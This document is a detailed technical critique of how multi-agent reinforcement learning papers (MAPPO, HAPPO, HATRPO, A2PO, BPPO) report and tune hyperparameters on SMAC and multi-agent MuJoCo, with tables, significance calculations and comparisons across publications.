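| Mini-batches | 1, or 2 on one map | 1, or 2 on two maps | 1 (critic) | as MAPPO |

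On 5m_vs_6m, MAPPO and A2PO both use ten epochs with ε = 0.05. HAPPO uses five epochs with the same ε, and HATRPO uses δ = 0.01.

Yu and colleagues calculate batch size in two ways in the same supplement. In one place they count 400 steps from each of eight parallel environments, which makes 3,200. In another they also multiply by the number of agents, which makes 16,000 on 5m_vs_6m and 86,400 on 27m_vs_30m. Someone who copies the batch size without its definition could be wrong by a factor of 27.

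HATRPO's δ has the widest spread, from 0.001 on 6h_vs_8z and 27m_vs_30m to 0.06 on MMM2 and corridor. Step length grows with the square root of δ, so the largest value allows steps nearly eight times as long as the smallest. Team size can't be the reason for the spread, because 6h_vs_8z and corridor both have six allied units but are at opposite ends of the range.

HATRPO may be very sensitive to δ, with each map needing its own value. The same table could also arise if δ hardly mattered and a different value scored best on each map by chance. The scores for the other values would show which explanation is right, but Zhong and colleagues don't report them.

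The published clipping thresholds don't fit well with Sun and colleagues' argument that ε should shrink as the team grows. MAPPO uses ε = 0.05 on three maps, which have three, five and eight agents, but ε = 0.2 on 25m and 27m_vs_30m, which have 25 and 27. HAPPO looks slightly closer to the prediction, since its ε is lower than MAPPO's on four of the ten maps, including 27m_vs_30m, and never higher. A small ε would make sense for HAPPO because it reduces noise in the training signal of agents updated later. But HAPPO still uses ε = 0.2 on 25m.

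A2PO uses MAPPO's ε on all twelve maps. Wang and colleagues state that they tuned a few hyperparameters and took the rest from MAPPO. A2PO clips differently, so MAPPO's ε is not necessarily the best value for it, and any disadvantage from reusing that value would fall on A2PO, not MAPPO.

### A2PO on multi-agent MuJoCo

For multi-agent MuJoCo, Wang and colleagues do report learning rates. The actor and critic use the same learning rate, and the batch size is 4,000 steps throughout. The last column gives λ. A higher λ makes the advantage estimates rely more on the rewards the agents actually collected and less on the critic's predictions.

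| Robot | Learning rate | Epochs | ε | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Walker2d, HumanoidStandup | 0.0003 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.93 |
| Humanoid | 0.0003 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| Ant | 0.0003 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.93 |
| Hopper | 0.0001 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

Wang and colleagues tested 14 tasks but chose these values once per robot, regardless of how they divided its joints. Zhong and colleagues instead use different settings for Walker with two agents and with six. Using one ε per robot is easier to defend in Wang and colleagues' code than elsewhere, because the code averages the joints' probabilities, which keeps the robot's nominal range the same for any number of agents. Only the number of blocks, the groups in which agents take their turns, depends on the division. The 17-agent Humanoid has five blocks and the eight-agent Ant has four.

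The appendix also describes how Wang and colleagues chose the baselines' settings, which many papers leave out. They rebuilt every policy-gradient method on top of MAPPO's code, with the same network structures, and ran the same kind of grid search for each. The search tried every combination of a few listed values for the learning rate, λ and, for larger teams, the number of blocks.

This is better practice than tuning only the new method, but it may not give every method the same number of attempts. MAPPO, for instance, has no blocks to choose, so with three candidate values per hyperparameter it would get nine settings and A2PO would get 27. A2PO also uses a different number of epochs from MAPPO on three SMAC maps (12 instead of 15 on MMM, and 8 instead of 5 on 3s5z and 6h_vs_8z). The number of epochs isn't among the three hyperparameters in the search, so these values must have been chosen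 in some other way.

### Missing baseline values

Wang and colleagues report A2PO's settings but not the values their search found for MAPPO, CoPPO or HAPPO. This omission matters most where a baseline does badly. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, HAPPO won only 37.5% of battles, 45 points behind MAPPO. Zhong and colleagues run HAPPO on that map with ε = 0.1 and two mini-batches, whereas MAPPO's published settings are ε = 0.2 and one mini-batch. If Wang and colleagues used MAPPO's ε for HAPPO, as they did for A2PO, that choice may explain part of the gap. Their HAPPO also shares one network among all agents, so the gap has at least two possible causes, and a reader cannot rule out either.

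MAPPO's scores provide a rough check on how well the search tuned the baselines. Wang and colleagues' MAPPO has a lower median than Yu and colleagues' (the version that scored 89.1% on 5m_vs_6m) on eight of the twelve maps and a higher median on none. The largest gaps are on 3s5z and 8m_vs_9m, where Wang and colleagues report 84.4% and Yu and colleagues report 96.9%.

Over the nine maps in Wang and colleagues' main results, A2PO leads their MAPPO baseline by 8.2 points on average. Yu and colleagues' MAPPO medians on the same maps average 92.6%, and against those A2PO would lead by 4.3 points, about half as much. Training length or game version could explain some of the gap between the two sets of MAPPO results, so the gap doesn't prove that the baseline was badly tuned.

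### Missing search ranges

Yu and colleagues list the values they searched over, so a reader can check whether the best one lies at the edge of the range. If it does, a better value may lie outside the range.

The number of epochs for MAPPO on SMAC was chosen from 5, 10 and 15. The chosen value was 15 on twelve maps and 5 on seven, so 19 of the 22 maps use a value at the edge of the range tried. On many easy maps this hardly matters, because MAPPO wins every battle anyway. An edge value could matter on 5m_vs_6m, where the chosen clipping parameter ε of 0.05 is the smallest of the six values tried (0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5) and MAPPO still loses about one battle in nine.

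Yu and colleagues list four candidate learning rates, from 0.0001 to 0.001, and chose 0.0005 on all 22 maps for both MAPPO and QMIX. Separate searches on each map would be unlikely to produce the same value every time by chance. Either 0.0005 is better on every map, or the team settled on it early and tuned the other hyperparameters with it fixed.

Nobody can make the same check on HATRPO, because Zhong and colleagues report the δ they used on each map but not the other values they tried. The largest δ they report is 0.06, used on two maps. If that was the largest value they tried, HATRPO may do better on those maps with a larger one. If they also tried 0.1 and 0.2 and saw training collapse, 0.06 is a well-supported choice. Wang and colleagues' description, "a small collection of hyper-parameters", leaves the same doubt about every method in their comparison.

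Zhong and colleagues took MAPPO's and QMIX's SMAC settings from Yu and colleagues, and write that they kept HAPPO's and HATRPO's "comparable with the baselines for fairness purposes". The batch sizes match, and so do the learning rates, except for HATRPO's critic on 6h_vs_8z, but the discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count, differs. MAPPO uses γ = 0.99 on every map, and Yu and colleagues did not search over it, while HAPPO uses 0.95 on seven of the ten maps. A reward 50 steps away counts for 61% of its value at γ = 0.99 and 8% at γ = 0.95, so this substantially changes what the agents are trained to optimize. HAPPO's critic input also varies from map to map. Zhong and colleagues seem to have adjusted their own method in ways they did not try on the baseline, and it is hard to say how much that helped without the search ranges.

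### Missing search effort

Readers can't tell from the ranges alone how many settings a team tried. Yu and colleagues' SMAC grid for MAPPO has 1,728 combinations, from four learning rates, three numbers of epochs, three numbers of mini-batches, two activation functions, six clipping thresholds, two ways of scaling the initial weights and two network types. Their grid for QMIX has 96, from four learning rates, six ways of updating the target network (a slower-changing copy that stabilises training), two activation functions and two initial scales.

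Yu and colleagues describe the two searches as equal in size, so they presumably ran only part of the MAPPO grid. The running time also suggests this. Wang and colleagues timed one MAPPO run on 3s5z at about three and a half hours, so running all 1,728 combinations once would take about eight months of machine time for one map. Yu and colleagues don't say which combinations they ran or how many training runs they spent on each algorithm. They also don't list separate settings for IPPO, so it is unclear whether they tuned it separately or used MAPPO's values. This omission matters because the two methods differ by less than two points on 5m_vs_6m.

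Trying more hyperparameter settings tends to raise a method's best score even when the settings make no difference. Suppose every setting in a search is equally good, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of five points. The best of three scores will then exceed the true average by about 4 points on average, and the best of ten by nearly 8. A team that tries ten settings of its own method and three of a rival method can therefore expect a lead of about 3.5 points by chance. For comparison, Wang and colleagues report results in which HAPPO leads MAPPO by 3.1 points on 5m_vs_6m. A team can remove this bias by retraining each chosen setting with new random seeds and reporting only the new runs.

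### Settings that pass from paper to paper

Researchers commonly reuse published settings, and they have decent reasons to. Tuning takes a lot of time and compute. A method's inventors also have a strong incentive to make it look good, so their settings are usually a safer choice than those a rival team finds after brief tuning. Zhong and colleagues reuse settings from earlier papers for their baselines on SMAC, its successor SMACv2, a football game and a pair of simulated robot hands.

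A published setting belongs to a particular implementation, but later papers often change the implementation. *Backpropagation Through Agents* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is an example. In its method, BPPO, agents choose actions in a fixed order, each seeing the choices before its own, and gradients pass back from later agents to earlier ones. The paper compares BPPO with MAPPO, HAPPO and ARMAPPO, a version of MAPPO in which agents also choose in order. All four run on MAPPO's code, and for fairness Li, Zhao and colleagues kept "all hyper-parameters unchanged at the origin best-performing status."

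On SMACv2, which adds more randomness to the battles, Li and colleagues report the same settings for all four methods: a clipping threshold of ε = 0.2 and batches of 10,000 steps, from 50 parallel environments with 200 steps each. Zhong and colleagues, whose paper appeared a year earlier and shares authors with the one that introduced HAPPO, had used ε = 0.05 and batches of 3,200 steps on that benchmark. HAPPO therefore ran with four times the clipping threshold and about three times the batch size that its developers had chosen. Over ten million steps, the larger batch cuts the number of updates from 3,125 to 1,000. It is unclear how these differences affected HAPPO's results.

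Li and colleagues also gave each agent its own network, while MAPPO's published SMAC settings come from agents that share one. Yu and colleagues found that separate networks cut MAPPO's median win rate from 89.1% to 44.4% on 5m_vs_6m, and from 88.3% to 11.4% on 6h_vs_8z. They don't report whether they retuned the settings for separate networks, so some of that drop may be due to tuning. Either way, settings that suit a shared network may well not suit separate ones.

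Nothing in the published settings suggests that BPPO was tuned separately, since all four methods use the same learning rates, epochs, ε and batch size on each benchmark. But with shared settings, a method may do badly because the settings don't suit it. On HalfCheetah 6x1, BPPO wins by a wide margin and ARMAPPO's return falls below zero, which means that the robot moves backwards or moves too little to offset the penalty on its motor commands. All four methods use a learning rate of 0.0003, five epochs, ε = 0.2 and 4,000-step batches there, the same values that Wang and colleagues chose for A2PO on HalfCheetah. I would want to see results at a second learning rate before blaming the algorithm.

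In two small matrix games from the same paper, the original version of the baseline ARMAPPO missed the best joint action. It found that action after Li and colleagues made a modest change, converting the earlier agents' actions into longer vectors before feeding them to the network.

### A survey of 75 papers

A handful of appendices can't show how typical these habits are. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning from 2016 to 2022. They searched for terms such as "Multi-agent RL" and "Benchmarking MARL", followed up reference lists, and kept peer-reviewed papers in English that dealt only with cooperation. Their collection is broad but not a random sample, and they don't claim it covers the whole field.

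For each paper, they recorded by hand the algorithms, the tasks and game versions, the scores, the number of training runs, the measure of uncertainty, and how often and for how long the team tested its agents. Where a paper had only a graph, they read the final score off the curve. Their list of recorded items does not include learning rates, clipping thresholds or tuning effort. The survey therefore shows how papers report their evaluations, but not how many omit their hyperparameters.

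About a third of the papers (33.8%) gave no measure of uncertainty, and 26.6% did not specify whether a score was a mean, a median or something else. Many did not report how often agents were tested or how many test episodes were used. Around 40% of the 2021 papers had no ablation study, an experiment that removes one component of a method to measure its effect. Among papers that used SMAC, the most common number of training runs was five.

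The most common test procedure was to run 32 episodes every 10,000 steps. With 32 episodes, one extra win raises the win rate by 3.1 percentage points. On 5m_vs_6m, Wang and colleagues report medians of 84.4% for MAPPO, 87.5% for HAPPO and 90.6% for A2PO, which correspond to 27, 28 and 29 wins out of 32.

Gorsane and colleagues collected published results for QMIX, the most popular algorithm in their survey, to see how stable a baseline's score is across papers. The scores differed widely on several SMAC maps. They then looked more closely at MMM2, using results from twelve papers that trained for between 2 million and 60 million steps. Training length and game version explained some of the variation, but scores still differed between papers that matched on both and on every other detail they reported. Gorsane and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to unreported differences in implementation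 or evaluation. These could include unequal tuning, a bug or a lucky set of seeds, but the survey has no data that could distinguish between them.

This makes it risky to copy a baseline's score from another paper, as Wang and colleagues did for QMIX. An honest team can choose among several published QMIX scores for the same map, and its method may beat some and lose to others.

The choice of maps can also change a ranking. Gorsane and colleagues used the original SMAC data for 14 maps, with five training runs per algorithm, to compare QMIX with VDN, a simpler method that adds up the agents' action scores. QMIX was clearly better. They then compared the same training runs on only six of the maps, two from each level of difficulty, which is a normal number for a paper to use. On those six, the difference in final performance disappeared and VDN learned faster.

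This pattern is weaker in Wang and colleagues' results, where HAPPO trails MAPPO by an average of 6.8 points over the nine maps in their main table and 5.2 points over all twelve maps in their appendix.

Gorsane and colleagues ended their literature search in April 2022, before the A2PO and BPPO papers were published, and proposed a standard evaluation protocol in response to their findings. *How much can change in a year?* (2023) revisited evaluation in the field. The 2024 BPPO paper reports means and standard deviations over five seeds and lists its settings for every benchmark, so it avoids several of the omissions that Gorsane and colleagues counted. However, its HAPPO baseline used a clipping threshold four times the one HAPPO's developers had chosen for SMACv2.

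## One comparison published twice: HAPPO and HATRPO against MAPPO

HAPPO's developers compared it with MAPPO on MAMuJoCo in 2021 and again in 2023, with very different settings. In the first paper, Kuba and colleagues reported that HAPPO and HATRPO beat MAPPO on every task. In the second, Zhong and colleagues, including Kuba, raised the actor learning rate at least a hundredfold, and on five of six tasks MAPPO trailed HAPPO only "by not very large margins". The 2021 learning rate may have been too low and hurt MAPPO more than HAPPO. The two papers are consistent with this explanation but can't prove it, because several other things changed between them.

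### Two sets of settings for the same robots

In the 2021 comparison, IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO used the same actor learning rate, clipping threshold and number of epochs on every MAMuJoCo task. HATRPO, which has no actor learning rate, had a KL limit chosen separately for each task. In the 2023 comparison, HAPPO and MAPPO still had identical settings, but those settings varied between tasks.

| MAMuJoCo setting | 2021 paper | 2023 paper |
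|---|---|---|
| Actor learning rate (PPO-type methods) | 0.000005 | 0.0005, or 0.001 on one task |
| Clipping threshold ε | 0.2 | 0.05 or 0.1 |
| Epochs | 5 | 5, 10 or 15 |
| HATRPO's KL limit δ | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Batch size (environment steps) | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Hidden layers | smaller | three layers of 128 units |

The 2021 learning rate for MAMuJoCo is unusually low. Kuba and colleagues used 0.0005 on SMAC, which is a hundred times higher, and Wang and colleagues used rates 20 to 60 times higher for A2PO on MAMuJoCo. HATRPO's KL limit was also much tighter on MAMuJoCo than on SMAC, where it was 0.06.

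Only HATRPO's setting varied by task in 2021, so it was the only method visibly tuned to each robot. Kuba and colleagues may have tried other learning rates for the PPO-type methods and found one value best everywhere, but that would be surprising for robots as different as a two-legged runner and a 17-joint humanoid. When Zhong and colleagues later chose settings task by task, they arrived at a different combination for each of their six tasks.

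### How far a network can move at each learning rate

The Adam optimiser makes the effect of the learning rate fairly easy to estimate. At each step, it changes a parameter by

learning rate × m / (√v + 0.00001)

where m is a running average of the parameter's gradient and v is a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient keeps the same sign and size, m/√v is close to 1 and the parameter moves by about one learning rate per step. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the parameter moves much less. The overall size of the gradient mostly cancels out, so large rewards can't make up for a low learning rate.

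Ten million environment steps in batches of 4,000 make 2,500 batches, and five epochs on each make 12,500 Adam steps. A parameter that always moves in the same direction can travel about 0.06 at the 2021 learning rate and about 6 at 0.0005. Real parameters change direction often. If each step's direction were random, the typical distance would be √12,500, or about 112, learning rates, which is 0.0006 at the 2021 rate and 0.06 at 0.0005. For comparison, the weights in a layer with 128 inputs usually start with magnitudes around 0.1.

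The same calculation for each of Zhong and colleagues' tasks, allowing for runs in which the learning rate falls steadily to zero, gives these upper limits:

| Task | Learning rate | Epochs | ε | Greatest travel | HATRPO's δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 4x2 | 0.0005 | 5 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 0.005 |
| HalfCheetah 2x3 | 0.0005 | 15 | 0.05 | 18.8 | 0.01 |
| Hopper 3x1 | 0.0005, falling | 10 | 0.05 | 6.3 | 0.001 |
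| Walker 2x3 | 0.001, falling | 5 | 0.05 | 12.5 | 0.01 |
| Walker 6x1 | 0.0005 | 5 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 0.005 |
| Humanoid 17x1 | 0.0005, falling | 5 | 0.1 | 3.1 | none listed |

These limits are 50 to 300 times the 2021 figure of 0.06. The ratio is 300 on HalfCheetah 2x3 because Zhong and colleagues tripled the number of epochs and multiplied the learning rate by 100.

The 2021 figure assumes one optimiser step per epoch. The 2023 experiments also take one step per epoch on every task except Walker 2x3, which has two mini-batches per epoch and so takes two. If the 2021 code split its batches into many mini-batches, the gap between the papers would be much smaller. With 40 mini-batches, for example, the greatest travel in 2021 would be 2.5 rather than 0.06. In a rerun of the 2021 experiments, it would be worth checking the number of mini-batches before attributing the gap to the learning rate.

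Even if each weight could move by only 0.06, the robots could learn something, though they had little room for wasted steps. Suppose a motor's average command comes from an output layer with 64 inputs, each about 1 in size. If all 64 weights move by 0.06 in helpful directions, the command shifts by about 4, which is twice the width of the motor's whole range, from −1 to 1.

The same assumptions give a rough comparison with HATRPO. In one 2021 update of HAPPO or MAPPO, five Adam steps can change each weight by at most 0.000025. The output layer can therefore shift the average command by at most 0.0016, or 0.004σ if the policy's standard deviation σ is 0.4. HATRPO can shift it by 0.014σ at δ = 0.0001 and 0.045σ at δ = 0.001, between three and eleven times as far. Changes in earlier layers would add to the figure for HAPPO and MAPPO, but HATRPO could probably still change its policy more in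 each update.

Clipping would have had little effect at that pace. For an action one standard deviation from the mean, a shift of 0.004σ changes the probability ratio by about 0.4%, far below the 20% at which clipping takes effect with ε = 0.2. If the estimate is even roughly right, the 2021 runs of IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO almost never reached the clipping limit, and the learning rate alone determined how fast they learned.

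### Why a low learning rate could favour HAPPO

HAPPO and MAPPO had the same learning rate in 2021, but a bad choice would hurt MAPPO more, because MAPPO trained one network for all the agents while HAPPO trained one for each. On a robot with six agents, the weights in each network can move only 0.06, so MAPPO's single network has to learn six behaviours within the same limit that each HAPPO network has for one. Adding up the gradients from six agents doesn't give MAPPO longer steps, because Adam cancels out the gradient's size.

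A learning rate that is too low should therefore hurt MAPPO more as the number of agents grows. In 2021, Kuba and colleagues found that HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents and took this as evidence for sequential updates, but too low a learning rate for MAPPO would produce the same pattern.

HATRPO's position relative to HAPPO also changed as the settings would suggest. Between the two papers, δ rose by at most a factor of 100. Since HATRPO's step length grows with the square root of δ, its largest permitted step grew by at most a factor of ten, while the distance HAPPO and MAPPO could travel grew by a factor of 50 to 300. In 2021, HATRPO stood out. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues credit HAPPO with the best MAMuJoCo results among on-policy methods, which learn only from data collected by their current policies. They describe HATRPO as strong and steady on most tasks.

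### What else changed

The higher learning rate came with larger networks, tighter clipping, more epochs on some tasks and new code. Any of these changes could have helped MAPPO catch up. A larger network makes it easier to fit six behaviours into one set of parameters. Zhong and colleagues call their new implementation more "effective" than the previous one, so the code may also have improved the scores.

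The size of the change is also hard to determine, because Zhong and colleagues present their MAMuJoCo returns as learning curves, averaged over at least three training runs, without a table of final scores. A margin that is "not very large" on a curve could still be a few hundred points, which may or may not exceed the spread between runs. They also left IPPO out of the second comparison, so they did not retest its poor 2021 results under the new settings.

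HAPPO and MAPPO also share one list of settings for each task, and Zhong and colleagues don't say which method they used to choose the values. If they picked the values that gave HAPPO its best return, those values may have suited MAPPO less well, and the remaining margins would be too large. If they picked them for MAPPO, the margins would understate HAPPO's advantage. The first seems more likely to me because teams usually spend most of their tuning on the method they are developing, but this is a guess.

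Sharing a list also makes tasks hard to compare with each other. Zhong and colleagues conclude that HAPPO's lead grows as the agents' roles become more diverse. Walker 2x3 and Walker 6x1 would be a natural pair for testing this because they use the same robot, but their settings differ. The two-agent version has twice the starting learning rate, half the clipping threshold, two mini-batches instead of one, and a learning rate that falls to zero. Only the six-agent version has a small bonus for keeping actions random. Any of these differences could make HAPPO's lead larger on one task than on the other.

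Zhong and colleagues answer the charge that their baselines were weak. They reimplemented MAPPO for MAMuJoCo and made sure that its performance "matches or exceeds" the results in the original paper and in later ones. That rules out a badly broken baseline and is more than many papers offer, but it is a weak guarantee on this benchmark. Yu and colleagues, who introduced MAPPO, didn't run it on MAMuJoCo, so the scores for comparison came from later papers, including the 2021 one with its learning rate of 0.000005. MAPPO could comfortably exceed those scores and still be well short of its best.

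### SMAC, where the learning rate stayed the same

SMAC provides a useful check because both papers used an actor learning rate of 0.0005 there. In 2021, Kuba and colleagues tested three maps, and HAPPO, HATRPO and MAPPO all reached a 100% win rate on them. Zhong and colleagues tested ten harder maps and five from SMACv2. The SMACv2 map names give the race (Protoss, Terran or Zerg) and the team sizes. The table below gives the median win rates, with standard deviations in brackets.

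| Map | HAPPO | MAPPO | HATRPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m_vs_9m | 83.8 (4.1) | 87.5 (4.0) | 92.5 (3.7) | 92.2 (1.0) |
| 25m | 95.0 (2.0) | 100.0 (0.0) | 100.0 (0.0) | 89.1 (3.8) |
| 5m_vs_6m | 77.5 (7.2) | 75.0 (18.2) | 75.0 (6.5) | 77.3 (3.3) |
| 3s5z | 97.5 (1.2) | 96.9 (0.7) | 93.8 (1.2) | 89.8 (2.5) |
| 10m_vs_11m | 87.5 (6.7) | 96.9 (4.8) | 98.8 (0.6) | 95.3 (2.2) |
| MMM2 | 88.8 (2.0) | 93.8 (4.7) | 97.5 (6.4) | 87.5 (2.5) |
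| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 66.2 (3.1) | 70.0 (10.7) | 72.5 (14.7) | 87.5 (12.6) |
| 27m_vs_30m | 76.6 (1.3) | 80.0 (6.2) | 93.8 (2.1) | 45.3 (14.0) |
| corridor | 92.5 (13.9) | 97.5 (1.2) | 88.8 (2.7) | 82.8 (4.4) |
| 6h_vs_8z | 76.2 (3.1) | 85.0 (2.0) | 78.8 (0.6) | 92.2 (26.2) |
| protoss_5_vs_5 | 57.5 (1.2) | 56.2 (3.2) | 50.0 (2.4) | 65.6 (3.9) |
| terran_5_vs_5 | 57.5 (1.3) | 53.1 (2.7) | 56.8 (2.9) | 62.5 (3.8) |
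| zerg_5_vs_5 | 42.5 (2.5) | 40.6 (7.0) | 43.8 (1.2) | 34.4 (2.2) |
| zerg_10_vs_10 | 28.4 (2.2) | 37.5 (3.2) | 34.6 (0.2) | 40.6 (3.4) |
| zerg_10_vs_11 | 16.2 (0.6) | 29.7 (3.8) | 19.3 (2.1) | 25.0 (3.9) |

PKU-MARL, the Peking University group that publishes the code, summarises these results by calling HAPPO and HATRPO "comparable to or better than MAPPO and QMIX". That is generous to HAPPO, which trails MAPPO on eight of the ten SMAC maps (by 4.1 points on average over all ten) and on two of the five SMACv2 maps. HATRPO does better, averaging 89.2% on the SMAC maps against MAPPO's 88.3%, but it trails MAPPO by 2.5 points on SMACv2.

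Many of the individual gaps are too small to interpret. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, HATRPO scored 72.5% with a standard deviation of 14.7, and MAPPO scored 70.0% with a standard deviation of 10.7. Zhong and colleagues used at least three training runs per method. With three each, the standard error of the difference is

√(14.7²/3 + 10.7²/3) ≈ 10.5 points

so the lead of 2.5 points is about a quarter of one standard error. Treating the medians as averages, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −28 to +33 points. The result is compatible with either method being far better than the other. To detect a true gap of 2.5 points reliably with this much spread, a team would need about 400 training runs of each method.

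The same test shows a difference between HAPPO and MAPPO at the usual 5% level on four of the fifteen maps (25m, 6h_vs_8z, zerg_10_vs_10 and zerg_10_vs_11), and MAPPO leads on all four. The 25m result is barely significant, and the test is poorly suited to it because MAPPO's runs show no spread. With fifteen comparisons, one false positive would be unsurprising, but chance alone would rarely produce four in the same direction. At the learning rate these papers used on SMAC, there is no evidence that HAPPO is better than MAPPO, and it is probably worse on a few maps.

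Zhong and colleagues use a looser rule that marks every score within one standard deviation of the highest as joint best, so more methods can tie when the top method's results vary more. On 6h_vs_8z, where QMIX leads with 92.2% and a standard deviation of 26.2, any method scoring above 66% counts as joint best.

HAPPO's two worst results in Wang and colleagues' comparison were on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and MMM2, where it trailed MAPPO by 45 and 39 points. In this table it trails by 3.8 and 5.0. HAPPO now has a separate network for each agent and settings from its own developers, so the large deficits were not a general property of sequential updates. It is still unclear whether the networks or the settings made the difference. Zhong and colleagues also trained on both maps for 20 million steps, which may also have helped.

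The baseline scores vary just as much. MAPPO's 75.0% on 5m_vs_6m is 13 to 14 points below the two medians from Yu and colleagues. Zhong and colleagues thank the MAPPO team for its original training data on SMAC, so the two papers may well report the same runs, scored in different ways. HAPPO's 77.5% is 2.5 points above the lower MAPPO figure and about 11 points below the higher ones.

QMIX on 6h_vs_8z is a more extreme case. Yu and colleagues measured 9.4%. Zhong and colleagues used the same implementation and settings, trained for 40 million steps, and got 92.2%. This map was among the best evidence in the earlier paper that PPO-type methods beat QMIX, but QMIX has the highest score on it in the later paper. Longer training is the most likely reason, although the standard deviation of 26.2 means at least one run ended far from the rest.

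On 27m_vs_30m, however, QMIX trained for only 10 million steps, while the other methods trained for 20 million. Zhong and colleagues stopped it early because a single full run would have taken more than ten days and 250 GB of memory. QMIX's 45.3% is therefore not comparable with the rest of the row.

In April 2022, Kuba and colleagues posted an "important ERROR for SMAC" on their code page, changing the discount factor γ from 0.99, the value in their earlier paper, to 0.95. They didn't say which value had produced the published curves, which anyone trying to reproduce those results would need to know. In the 2023 paper, HATRPO uses 0.95 on only three of the ten maps.

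### The 17-agent humanoid

Even with a higher learning rate, MAPPO failed on Humanoid 17x1, where each of 17 agents controls one joint. Zhong and colleagues found that it "completely fails to learn", while HAPPO trained the robot to walk. Both results are averages over three runs. This is the strongest evidence in the 2023 paper for HAPPO over MAPPO, because noise is much less likely to explain a complete failure than a margin of a few points.

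Zhong and colleagues blame the failure on parameter sharing. The 17 joints belong to dissimilar parts of the body, and they argue that one policy struggles to pick the right action for each, even when its input includes the agent's identity. That is plausible, but if it is correct, the failure shows that separate networks are better than a shared one on this robot, not that updating agents in turn is better than updating them together.

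The clipping threshold is another possible explanation. The 2023 settings use ε = 0.05 for tasks with two or three agents and ε = 0.1 for tasks with four or more. Sun and colleagues recommend the reverse, a smaller ε for larger teams. The joint probability ratio can nominally range from 0.90 to 1.10 with two agents at ε = 0.05, and from 0.17 to 5.05 with 17 agents at ε = 0.1. If simultaneous updates interfere with each other in any of these tasks, they should do so with 17 agents.

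HAPPO had the same threshold and nominal range, but each of its agents can compensate for the changes earlier agents have made. So the failure could reflect a real weakness of simultaneous updates that appears at ε = 0.1 and disappears at 0.02. It could also be a learning rate problem in the opposite direction from 2021, with a rate of 0.0005 too large for a network that controls 17 joints at once. Zhong and colleagues report only one setting for this task, which isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

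### Sequential updates or separate networks?

The 2023 comparison on MAMuJoCo still mixes sequential updates with separate networks, and telling their effects apart takes four versions of the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues ran three of them:

| | Separate networks | One shared network |
|---|---|---|
| Agents update in turn | HAPPO | HAPPO with sharing, on two Walker tasks |
| Agents update together | not run | MAPPO |

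An ablation study on Walker 2x3 and Walker 6x1 tested HAPPO with a shared network. Sharing made HAPPO converge to worse policies, and the decline was larger with six agents than with two. Zhong and colleagues present this as support for their design, and it does support separate networks. It also weakens the case for sequential updates, because if sharing alone can make HAPPO worse, it could also explain why MAPPO trails HAPPO.

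The ablation probably makes sharing a network look more harmful than it is. Wang and colleagues cut the number of epochs when agents share a network, but Zhong and colleagues don't mention doing so. If they kept the settings for Walker 6x1, their shared network took six times as many optimiser steps per batch as MAPPO's, and some of the drop in performance may come from overtraining on old data.

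The same ablation compared HAPPO's random update order with a fixed one. On the six-agent Walker, the fixed order learned faster at first but then fell behind, so stopping the runs early would have reversed the ranking.

The missing version, MAPPO with separate networks, would show what sequential updates add. The closest substitute comes from a different benchmark, Bi-DexterousHands, in which two simulated robot hands manipulate objects. MAPPO uses separate networks there to match earlier published results on those tasks, and HAPPO still beat it on all three tasks, over three runs each. Zhong and colleagues take this as evidence for sequential updates, and it is better evidence than the MAMuJoCo comparison because parameter sharing can't be the cause. But they ran MAPPO with the benchmark's own code and official settings, and HAPPO with their own code and settings, so differences in tuning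 could explain the result.

Zhong and colleagues say they kept parameter sharing elsewhere to be consistent with MAPPO's official results. That is reasonable on SMAC, where Yu and colleagues found that separate networks made MAPPO much worse. But MAMuJoCo had no official MAPPO results to match, and Zhong and colleagues themselves argue that it requires different policies for different body parts. Parameter sharing may therefore handicap MAPPO on MAMuJoCo.

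Their code could have run the missing version, MAPPO without parameter sharing, since they trained their own implementation of it on a small communication task, Speaker Listener. PKU-MARL also publishes the tuned settings for every environment and a one-line command that runs an experiment from them, so other teams can change a single value and rerun the experiment.

Searching over learning rates for MAPPO would take a modest amount of computing time. On a desktop computer with one graphics card, Zhong and colleagues measured about 409 seconds per million steps for HAPPO on Walker 6x1, and MAPPO with separate networks should take about as long. Testing five learning rates with three runs each, at ten million steps per run, would then take about 17 hours. The same search on the 17-agent humanoid, where MAPPO failed, would take about 40 hours.

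## Experiments that vary one setting at a time

The learning rate, clipping threshold, network size and code all changed between the two HAPPO papers, so a reader can't tell which change closed the gap with MAPPO. Several teams have run controlled experiments on IPPO and MAPPO, mostly on SMAC, changing one setting and keeping the rest fixed. They found that a single choice can change a win rate by tens of percentage points. Far fewer teams have run such experiments on HAPPO or HATRPO, or on multi-agent MuJoCo.

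### Can a lower learning rate replace clipping?

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues wanted to know why IPPO did so much better on SMAC than independent actor-critic (IAC), an older method that also trains each agent separately but without clipping. IPPO clips the agents' probability ratios (policy clipping) and changes in the critic's estimates (value clipping).

One study trained IPPO on six SMAC maps with different combinations of policy clipping and value clipping. Without either, IPPO becomes a variant of IAC, and the agents did poorly on all six maps. Policy clipping was essential, while value clipping helped only on some maps, such as corridor and MMM2.

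The version with no clipping did not catch up with IPPO when its learning rate was lowered. This suggests that clipping does more than slow learning down, since a smaller learning rate would have the same effect.

A lower learning rate shrinks every step, including the useful ones, whereas clipping affects only actions whose probability has already changed a lot. An experimenter therefore can't skip the search over the clipping parameter ε by trying more learning rates.

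The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, though. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues show the win rates as curves and don't give the reduced learning rates or the number of training runs, so it is unclear how many lower rates they tried. The slowed-down version also lacked value clipping, so part of the remaining gap on corridor and MMM2, where value clipping helped, could come from the critic.

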